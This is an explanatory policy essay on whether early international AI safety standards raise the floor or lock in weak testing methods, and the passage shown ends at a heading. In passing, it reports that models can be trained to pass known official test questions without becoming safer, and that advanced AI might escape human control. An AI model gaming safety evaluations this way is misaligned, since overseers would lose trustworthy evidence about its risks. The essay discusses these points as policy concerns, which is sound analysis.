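# Does early international harmonization of AI safety standards raise the minimum or lock in weak methods?

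## What AI safety standards are and who makes them

AI safety standards are published documents that set out common ways to describe, manage and test the risks of AI. Most are written by committees of experts, under organisations that also set standards for products such as shipping containers and medical equipment. Governments have recently taken more interest in them. In September 2026 the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, follows up on that commitment.

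Methods for testing AI models are still changing quickly, so the timing of any agreement matters. If many countries adopt one method now, that could require every developer to do better, or it could keep everyone using a poor test.

Suppose thirty countries agreed on a single test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, and barred any model that failed it. Developers that had never checked for this risk would have to start. But if the test consisted of exam questions, and the real danger was a model coaching someone through weeks of laboratory work, all thirty countries would miss that danger, and all thirty would have to agree to a better test. Material for such a test already exists. In October 2026 the data company Scale, working with a US government centre, published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models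 in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

### Standards, regulations and specifications

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the international standards on AI. They define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi prefer this definition to a looser one that would include any influential rulebook from a business consortium. Their study draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts and uses fairness in language models as its example, so applying its findings to dangerous capabilities requires some caution.

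A standard in this sense is not binding by itself, unlike a technical regulation, which is a mandatory government rule on a product's characteristics or how its maker produces it.

A detailed technical specification gives the exact requirements that a product or test has to meet. For many products, the standard itself is this detailed. A standard with the dimensions and performance requirements of a shipping container, for example, gives a factory enough to build and test one. Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI is different, at least for now. An AI standard might require a developer to test for harmful bias before release, but leave the questions and scoring to a separate specification, such as the benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons produces. Countries could then agree on the standard and still allow the specification to change.

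### Four kinds of safety standard

The simplest kind of standard defines vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and concepts so that regulators and laboratories in different countries use the same words to mean the same things. It came out in July 2022 and is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022). ChatGPT was released a few months later, and the standard soon needed an amendment to add terms for generative AI. The German standards body, DIN (2025), dates the start of that project to May 2024. The main international vote on the draft closed about a year and a half later, in November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAmd 1* (2025) from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

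A process standard deals with how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and procedures a company uses to handle AI risk. The company follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Two companies can therefore both meet the standard while testing their models in very different ways, even if one company's testing is poor.

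Test-method standards specify how to take measurements. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, roughly whether a network's output stays reliable when its input changes. One part sets out formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and a later project covers statistical methods. Much of the test development for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, happens outside the formal standards bodies. Two examples are DualChem and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for public comment on 24 November. Uplift is the extra help that access to a model gives a person at some task. Neither DualChem nor the NIST draft is a standard in the ISO/IEC sense.

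Finally, risk thresholds mark the point where stricter duties begin. The clearest numerical examples are in laws and treaty proposals. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold spread. Regulators like training computation because they can count it and it tends to rise with capability. But as algorithms improve, models reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and some researchers want it revised every couple of months. Other proposals base the threshold on evaluation results,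 so any flaws in the evaluation also affect the threshold.

The concern about locking in weak methods applies mostly to tests and thresholds. An outdated test lets through models that a better one would have stopped, which is more serious than the confusion an outdated definition causes.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC run their AI work through a joint committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017 and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, whatever its size. Countries that commit to working actively on the committee are called participating members, or P-members.

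The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set the procedure for developing a standard. It usually starts when a national body proposes one. The committee's members vote on the proposal, normally over 12 weeks, and it needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five must also commit experts to the work. A working group then writes successive working drafts. Its experts act as individuals at this stage, not as national delegates, according to ISO's account of the voting.

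The draft then goes to the national bodies for comment, for eight weeks by default. New drafts follow until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and a determined opponent has no veto. The chair can also skip the comment stage.

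All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, it can put a final draft to a six-week vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content. A draft that needs no such changes goes straight to publication.

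Roberts and Ziosi give the usual development time as 18, 24 or 36 months. A proposal that goes straight to the enquiry vote can take as little as about nine months, according to a training chart in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*. ISO or IEC staff automatically cancel a project that has not reached final approval after 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 used nearly all the time available. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, according to the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and the standard was published about 38 months later, in December 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, two years after the work began.

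The first edition of a standard must come up for review within five years of publication. The committee can then withdraw it, revise it, or confirm it for up to 12 more years, and the Directives set no limit on the number of confirmations. The committee can also start a revision at any time, but the new text has to go through drafting and ballots again. Under these rules, a standard can be replaced promptly or stay in force for decades because nobody revises it.

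ISO and IEC have quicker routes for unsettled subjects. A committee may publish a Technical Specification on matters "still under development" after an eight-week ballot, and competing specifications may coexist. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Roberts and Ziosi think even the fast procedures are slow compared with AI development. They also warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to steer the result.

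### How a voluntary document gains force

Countries often begin by adopting the text of an international standard. India issued ISO/IEC 42001 as an identical national standard in July 2024 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*, 2024), and Slovenia published the European version in May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). Having the same standard in several countries is the simplest form of international harmonization, but it does not require any company to follow the standard.

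Legislatures can give a standard legal weight by writing it into a statute or by giving an advantage to those who follow it. In the EU, a company that complies with an officially cited European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and the authorities have to show otherwise, according to the European Commission. World trade rules also encourage governments to base their regulations on international standards where these exist. California and dozens of countries now want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Auditors need criteria, and published standards are the obvious source.

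Buyers can also give companies a financial reason to adopt standards. A public agency can require a certificate in procurement, and a private customer can require one by contract. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have changed the practices of all their suppliers this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this will happen in AI, because customers for general-purpose models are spread over every sector and no single one has that much influence. Their interviewees also saw a problem with certifying a model, since it may change soon afterwards. A certificate for the organisation stays useful longer, which favours process standards over tests.

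Courts can also give standards legal weight, though less directly. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may look at what the published standards recommended, even if the developer never agreed to follow them.

All of this depends on a document that outsiders can read. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that it had disclosed neither the text nor the metrics. Without those details, other countries could not adopt the framework.

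### The other bodies involved

The European counterpart of SC 42 is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It drafts the standards that support the AI Act.

Governments also cooperate outside the standards bodies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

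The American government's centre for this work is part of NIST. It was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By October, its British counterpart was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

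Among industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports on safety practice, and MLCommons builds benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi found that these consortia and the government institutes, all newer than the formal standards bodies, move faster and are closer to the companies that build the models. MLCommons has a formal liaison with SC 42, but the institutes' ties to the committee looked weak, which is awkward because the institutes do much of the work on testing methods. The AI Security Institute now hopes that the practices it develops with companies "could later inform formal technical standards", though it does not seek to impose requirements itself.

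### Why safety standards need outside pressure

Many familiar standards exist to make products work together. A rail wagon with the wrong wheel spacing cannot use the track, and nobody buys a plug that fits no socket, so firms write and follow compatibility standards with little outside pressure. AI has comparatively little need for compatibility, because a developer can run and sell a model without testing it the way other developers do.

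A safety standard addresses what economists call an externality, in this case harm to people who are not the model's customers, such as the victims of a chemical attack. A strict test costs the developer money, may delay a release, and may produce an unwelcome result. A firm that adopts it alone bears those burdens while its rivals do not. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards of this type typically need a push from regulation, reputation or customers. Their interviews support this conclusion. Take-up of international AI standards was low, except for ISO/IEC 42001, and several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. These developers' products work without the standards, so they have had little reason to learn the procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims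 about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

Developers have a selfish reason to want common rules, since a company that sells in forty countries would rather take one test than forty. But a lax common test would serve that purpose as well as a strict one and cost less, so commercial demand for harmonization doesn't indicate how strict the resulting standard will be.

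The market cannot be trusted to eliminate bad safety standards as it does bad technical ones. ISO once tried to write standards for the internet but lost out to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer body with more support. Users of a network protocol quickly find out if it does not work. But models that pass a weak safety test continue to be sold, and the test's flaws may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

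## The case for early international agreement

Supporters of early agreement think that strict testing puts a government at a disadvantage if rival governments do not require it, just as it does a company whose rivals do not test as strictly. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made this argument more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted AI laboratories to join the existing standards committees and help write rules for research as well as for finished products. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) went further and proposed a new international agency to help create uniform standards.

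### Competition between countries

Cihon feared a "race to the bottom in regulatory stringency". Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, so they offer incentives that speed up development. A government that adds strict safety duties risks losing those companies to a neighbour that has none, and the neighbour faces the same risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two countries, A and B, each choose between strict and lax testing of the models their companies build. Each country starts with 2 points. Strict testing in either country gives both countries 2 points of protection, because people in both use the models. The country that requires it loses 3 points from delayed releases and reduced investment.

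| Illustrative payoffs (A, B) | B tests strictly | B tests laxly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests strictly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A tests laxly** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by testing laxly, with 4 instead of 3 if B is strict and 2 instead of 1 if B is lax. The same is true for B, so both choose lax testing and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both tested strictly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test strictly would solve it if each country could see that the other was keeping its promise. A common standard makes that easier to see because it gives both countries the same definition of strict testing.

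The result depends on how much one country's strict testing protects the other. If strict testing gave 4 points to the country that required it and none to the other, each country would gain 4 points and lose 3 by requiring it, so both would test strictly without an agreement.

Cihon described the race as a long-term threat, not something already happening, and most of the newer evidence for it is what politicians and companies say about each other. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he hears the American president putting victory over China above everything else. This is one leader's paraphrase of another, and it does not show that any country has weakened a safety rule.

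OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the news site ai-today.org. The company also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. So competition does not always stop a developer from holding back alone, though one pause is easier to sustain than a permanent disadvantage.

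Cihon thought that public commitments to a standard would also build trust, since rivals would learn something about each other's practices without revealing their models. He acknowledged that standards could speed up the race by making AI development more efficient, but he thought enforceable safety standards would work against this.

### Models that cross borders

Even a country that resisted the temptation to relax its rules would be exposed to the effects of weaker rules elsewhere. Suppose a developer in a permissive country skips the chemical weapons test and publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download them, including someone planning a chemical attack in the country with the strictest rules. For harms of this kind, the weakest rules among countries with capable developers determine the risk for every country.

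In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues for compatible international standards on the grounds that models, research and expertise all move across borders.

The case for early agreement is strongest for models that people can download. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a country can bar the company from selling there, and a country with a large enough market could use that threat to demand tests without other countries' agreement. But a sales ban would not protect the country from a cyberattack that someone abroad carried out with the help of a downloaded model.

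For the same reason, it matters a great deal which countries join. Thirty careful countries gain little from an agreement if a leading developer works in a country outside it. Including the few countries whose companies can build the most capable models, above all the US and China, matters more than including all the others.

### Comparable results and borrowed standards

Common tests would also reduce duplicated work. If ten developers each release one model and thirty countries each insist on their own assessment, 300 assessments are needed, but ten could be enough if the countries accepted each other's results. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recommended something similar in *AI risk thresholds*, which it wrote for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Under its proposal, a model that one country with adequate AI laws had declared low-risk could enter another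 country's market without a further procedure.

Governments also can't compare results from separate tests. If one institute finds that a model completes 40% of the institute's hacking tasks, and another finds that a newer model completes 60% of a different set, the newer model may be more dangerous, or the second set may be easier. With a common method, governments could tell which, and track the risk from one model to the next.

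Most governments have no testing institute, and the international network of institutes has only ten members. Other countries could put a common standard into their laws and contracts without having to develop it themselves. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing documents, including ISO and NIST standards. Paula Bogantes Zamora is the technology minister of Costa Rica, which based its own AI strategy on international frameworks. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation.

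Cihon notes that international standards bodies have spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, which is some precedent for spreading AI safety standards the same way. But a country that adopts a test of how much a model helps people build weapons still needs access to the model and skilled people to run the test, or it has to trust someone else's results.

### Company practice as the default

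Without a public standard, the largest companies' practices are likely to become the standard. Auditors, courts and smaller developers need something to refer to, and the leading companies' published practices are the easiest to find. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and calls the result a fragmented system of private governance.

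Incident reporting may already be going this way. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose cases of its models behaving in ways it did not intend, and includes six reports. A week earlier, Lehane had said he hoped this work would inform federal reporting requirements. If no public body proposes its own format, OpenAI's has a good chance of becoming the usual one. Other private efforts include an industry plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's work as making safety practices interoperable across organisations and jurisdictions.

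This argument bears most directly on timing. A government could accept all the others as reasons to agree at some point and still prefer to wait for better tests. But if company practice is filling the gap in the meantime, a government that waits to avoid an imperfect public standard gets an imperfect private one instead, which becomes harder to replace as more people rely on it.

Cihon also favored acting early because he expected negotiations over AI standards to become more contentious, as standards negotiations had in telecommunications. CFG argues that, while scientists look for certainty, reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than none. It points out that radiology and food safety have used interim limits based on expert consensus where data were scarce. The comparison with radiology is limited, because radiation has agreed units of measurement, while experts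 still disagree about how to measure many AI risks.

### The proposals of September 2026

These arguments moved from research papers into diplomacy in autumn 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders and ministers on five continents. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

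By the next day, the signatories came from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was planning to broker a global agreement of his own during the UK's G20 presidency.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the same day as the call, sets out common measurements, protocols for reporting incidents, and a mechanism for keeping national and international standards complementary. The company wants the US to lead. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* that OpenAI recommended having safety institutes around the world work on standards through the American government's testing centre. The proposals came just after American and Chinese officials discussed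 notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared laboratory standards to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. OpenAI has an interest in shared standards, since it would have fewer sets of rules to follow and may gain from American leadership. But Lehane wants mandatory US requirements to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, which would burden OpenAI and spare smaller competitors.

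### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a joint declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Japanese developer Sakana AI was on the first list but not the second.

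Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission had signed the September call but were not on the Dutch government's list.

The declaration's signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They envisage common technical standards that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which is meant to address the worry about outdated tests. But it has no review date or procedure for revising a standard.

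| Subject | What signatories commit to | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Establish one, building on existing frameworks | Who writes it, and by when |
| Evaluation results | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format and create a shared public repository | The format, and who decides what is sensitive |
| Safety standards | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | How demanding those standards must be |
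| Independent testing | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | When it is appropriate, and how much access evaluators get |
| Shutdown | Developers build in ways to stop models under their control | What would oblige a developer to use them |
| Serious incidents | Share information and develop early-warning systems | Whether to have a cooperation mechanism, and its scope |

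The declaration holds each signatory only to safety standards that national authorities choose, so two countries could both comply fully while one demanded far more than the other. It therefore does not yet contain a common minimum, only a promise to work towards one. It sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc.

The published versions differ slightly. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification, which matters because countries that fear being undercut need a way to check on each other.

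### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

One objection to a common minimum is that developers and governments may go no further. A developer that has passed the international test can tell customers and courts that it did what the world's experts recommended. If a government asks for more, its own companies will object that foreign rivals face lighter rules.

Supporters reply that an international minimum can leave countries free to adopt stricter rules, as the Basel accords on bank capital and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay describe shared rules as a minimum that each country can build on. Lehane, discussing convergence among American states, writes that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

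This reply addresses the law but not the incentives. If competition pushes countries towards lax testing, as in the two-country example, it will also push them down to any minimum they agree on, so we should expect many to stop there. They could still be better off than without an agreement. If strictness is scored from 0 to 10 and the agreed minimum is 5, countries that would otherwise have settled at 2 have to improve, and the agreement does harm only where a country that would have chosen 8 comes down to 5. How much the agreement helps depends on how strict the countries with the leading developers would otherwise have been, and on whether they sign.

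## The case for waiting

People who want to delay international agreement argue that governments should first test advanced AI in their own ways and adopt common methods once they know which work. They can still favour strict national rules in the meantime. The most developed arguments for waiting come from research on banking and federal government, so applying them to AI takes some care.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes strong international institutions modelled on those for nuclear technology, but also predicts that practical experience with running evaluations will show governments where harmonization would be useful.

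### Learning from different national approaches

Suppose one country uses exam questions to check whether a model helps people make chemical weapons. Another compares how well volunteers do a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. If the model does badly in the exam but greatly improves the volunteers' work, both countries learn that the exam misses some of the risk. If both had used the exam from the start, they would have had no other result to compare it with.

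*In Search of the Holy Grail* (Mukand and Rodrik, 2005) models a government that can either copy a successful country or look for policies that suit its own conditions. Copying is easier, but a policy that worked abroad may fail under local conditions. Voters also struggle to tell whether a government is experimenting for their benefit or its own, so it may copy just to reassure them.

This argument for national variety is weaker for AI risks that differ little between countries. A model that can help someone make a chemical weapon in France can do the same in Kenya, so a good test in one country should work in the other. Local conditions matter more for harms that depend on language, law or how people use the model.

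*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) shows why governments may experiment too little when left alone: each can benefit from its neighbours' discoveries without paying for them. Suppose a good test is worth 10 points to each of two identical countries, an attempt to develop one costs 3, and half of all attempts succeed. A country on its own would try, because its expected gain of 5 exceeds the cost. But if its neighbour is already trying, its own attempt helps only when the neighbour fails. Its expected gain falls to 2.5, which is less than the cost, so it leaves the work to its neighbour. The two countries' expected total after costs is then 7 points, compared with 9 if both tried.

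Governments in the model also choose what kind of policy to try. They would learn most from each other by trying policies that both could use. But fairly similar governments may each pick a policy that suits the neighbour badly, to make the neighbour run its own experiments. They do this even when a different policy would suit them better at home.

Callander and Harstad propose letting governments experiment first, then having a central authority impose one of the resulting policies on everyone. This gives each government a reason to develop the policy that is chosen. In the basic two-government model in Callander and Harstad (2013), the working paper that preceded the article, this approach can do better than leaving governments alone only if experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed. With more governments, the chance of success has to be below one divided by their number, or below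 10% for the ten members of the international network of AI institutes. Harmonization can still be better if having identical policies is valuable enough in itself, as it might be for developers who want to take a single test.

AI may not fit the model's assumptions. Governments in the model can see which experiments succeeded, but a test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same reassuring result as a good test of a harmless AI system. Also, no central authority could impose the winning test on the US and China.

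The model also assumes that a failed experiment hurts only the government that tried it. Callander and Harstad quote the American judge Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That assumption does not hold for a dangerous AI model that anyone can download.

### When every country makes the same mistake

A mistake in a common rule affects every country that follows it at the same time. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, makes this argument about banking in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). The Basel accords required banks to hold less capital against assets that the rules classified as safe. According to Romano's *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan, but only $16 for $1,000 of highly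 rated mortgage-backed securities. Banks in many countries therefore had a reason to buy the same securities, and when American homeowners began to default, the banks got into trouble together. Goodhart and Wagner complained in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (2012) that the revised rules still did not account for how similar large banks had become.

The evidence that the common rules caused this is suggestive. On average, banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which did not have the same incentive from Basel. But Romano accepts that banks may copy each other without any rule. American regulators could also have required more capital on their own, but they held back, partly because politicians wanted more people to own homes.

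How far the argument applies to AI depends on how countries use their tests. Suppose three countries each have one developer, and all three developers build models with the same dangerous ability. Each test has a 20% chance of missing that ability, and a test that misses it in one model misses it in all three. The tests' errors are independent.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that all three models pass | Chance that at least one passes |
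|---|---|---|
| All countries use one common test | 20% | 20% |
| Each country uses its own test on its own developer | 0.8% | 49% |
| Every model must pass all three countries' tests | 0.8% | 0.8% |

When countries use different tests, they are much less likely to all miss the same problem, but it is more likely that at least one of them will miss it. That trade-off may be good for banks, since a crisis in one country usually does less damage than a crisis in all of them. It is bad for downloadable models, because a model released in one country can be used everywhere. Different tests protect against this only if countries run them on the same models and act on each other's results, which takes a lot of cooperation. They also help less if they share a weakness, for example because every institute relies on the same benchmarks.

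In the 2014 article, Romano proposes keeping the common Basel rules but letting a country depart from them if peer reviewers approve its alternative. The reviewers would then monitor the alternative's effect on the global financial system and disallow it if it increased the system's risk. One such alternative would replace the risk-based capital rule with a simple ratio of capital to total assets, plus a requirement to issue a certain type of debt.

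An AI version might let a country replace the common chemical weapons test with its own if reviewers thought the new test was at least as good, but they would have difficulty judging that. Romano cites a survey that found 31 ways to measure systemic risk, the danger that the whole financial system fails, and warns that no measure would stay the best for long. That is a good reason not to fix one measure in the rules, but it also makes it hard to tell whether departing from them has made things worse.

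### What people stop checking

An official safety certificate may lead people to drop other precautions. A hospital that would have spent three months trying out a medical chatbot might skip the trial if the chatbot had an international certificate. The developer might cut back its own testing for the same reason. If the official test was poor, patients could end up less safe than without it.

According to Romano, something similar happened before the financial crisis. Lenders who accepted mortgage-backed securities as collateral relied on the securities' AAA credit rating, the highest available, and did not investigate the borrower. The rating agencies gave the same high ratings to securities built on much riskier loans. When defaults rose, the lenders could not tell good collateral from bad, and many stopped lending.

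This is one case from finance, and AI buyers may behave differently. The lenders were professionals with their own money at stake, which makes it more worrying that they relied on the grade. But a buyer who currently checks nothing has no precautions to drop, so even a mediocre test could be an improvement.

Developers may also optimize for the test itself. Romano cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer that knows the official questions can train its model to give harmless answers to them without making it safer in general. National tests have this problem too, but a single international test would give every developer the same target.

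*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests a partial remedy: publishing each benchmark with a list of the languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out. A hospital could then see that nobody had tested its chatbot in the language its patients speak. The paper also recommends that evaluators measure how quickly they discover new kinds of harm, separately from how well they search for known ones.

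### Why deadlines favour existing texts

A committee in a hurry has a strong reason to start from an existing document. Its members would have to design a new test, try it out and settle their disagreements, whereas an existing text only needs editing. Anyone who dislikes that text has to produce an alternative before the deadline. An organisation with a finished document therefore has an advantage over one with a better method still in trials.

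Once a standard is agreed, the need for consensus can make its provisions hard to remove. Romano notes that Basel's definition of capital included items that mattered to Japanese, American, French and German banks. The accord's revision after the financial crisis limited those items but did not remove them.

The same could happen with AI if the Paris Declaration's signatories, who plan to build on existing frameworks, start from company documents such as OpenAI's reporting format. Supporters of early agreement also worry about company practice, but they see it as a reason to act soon because they think a quick official process would replace the companies' methods rather than adopt them.

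### Waiting is different from opposing regulation

Politicians who oppose AI regulation can sound as if they support waiting. On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". That wording would limit his objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would also cover strict rules at home.

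IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites White House press pool reports, also has the word "robust". In either wording, Trump objected to rules that would hold back the industry and did not say that better tests would change his position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety.

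According to *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* (2026), the usual objection to regulation is that it slows innovation and makes it harder for new companies to compete with established ones. A more accurate test would not answer this objection, and could strengthen it if the test cost more to run. Supporters of waiting, however, want better tests before countries harmonize standards. They also have a reason to welcome strict national testing now, because without it there would be few results to learn from.

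Some legal scholars also object to AI standards because they think questions about people's rights belong to legislatures, however good the science becomes. A standards committee can work out how to measure whether a recruitment tool rejects more women than men, but how large a difference the law should allow is a political decision.

### Whether countries would learn in time

Governments learn little from national experiments if nobody can compare the results. The lack of standard evaluation methods already makes AI safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen doubt that American states experiment as much as people assume, because states avoid risks and rely on each other's work. They also point out that policy experiments vary in rigour, for instance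 in whether they control for other possible causes of a result.

A well-designed experiment can settle a question. In 2004, the US securities regulator ran a randomised trial that relaxed a restriction on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the regulator changed the rule. But a single regulator designed that trial and collected the results. To settle a question in the same way, countries testing AI separately would at least have to agree on what to record and publish.

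Supporters of waiting can accept a common format for results. Romano objects to rules that push companies towards the same strategy, but countries could use different tests and still report their results in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that governments can coordinate without identical regulation, though they have to watch for gaps between their rules. However, publishing results can discourage experiments, because in Callander and Harstad's model a government has less reason to pay for its own when it can more easily copy a neighbour's success.

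The more serious problem is that harm may come before the learning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes regulation as "our only opportunity" to shape artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before it escapes human control. If so, a lesson from the first major failure might come too late to use. Governments could regulate now with their own tests while waiting for a common one. But if competition stops them from acting alone, as Cihon feared, waiting could leave them with no serious test.

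The case for waiting is therefore stronger for frequent harms than for rare disasters. If thousands of employers use AI to screen job applicants, governments can compare error rates under different rules within a year or two. Chemical attacks are too rare to study that way, so governments would have to judge their tests against controlled trials, such as the laboratory task with volunteers, and decide in advance what result would be good enough to stop waiting.

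## The case for agreeing in stages, and what the three views disagree about

Governments could agree on standards in stages. They could adopt common vocabulary, reporting formats and process standards now, and leave test methods and pass marks to faster-moving bodies until the science is settled. For example, thirty countries worried about chemical weapons would all require developers to test for that risk before releasing a model, record how they tested, and report serious incidents in the same format. If laboratory tasks with volunteers turned out to work better than exam questions, testers could switch without reopening the agreement.

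Developers in every participating country would have to test, as supporters of early agreement want. Countries could also try different tests and compare the results, as supporters of waiting want. But the agreement would not set a minimum quality for the tests, so a country could comply with a poor one.

### What governments could agree on now

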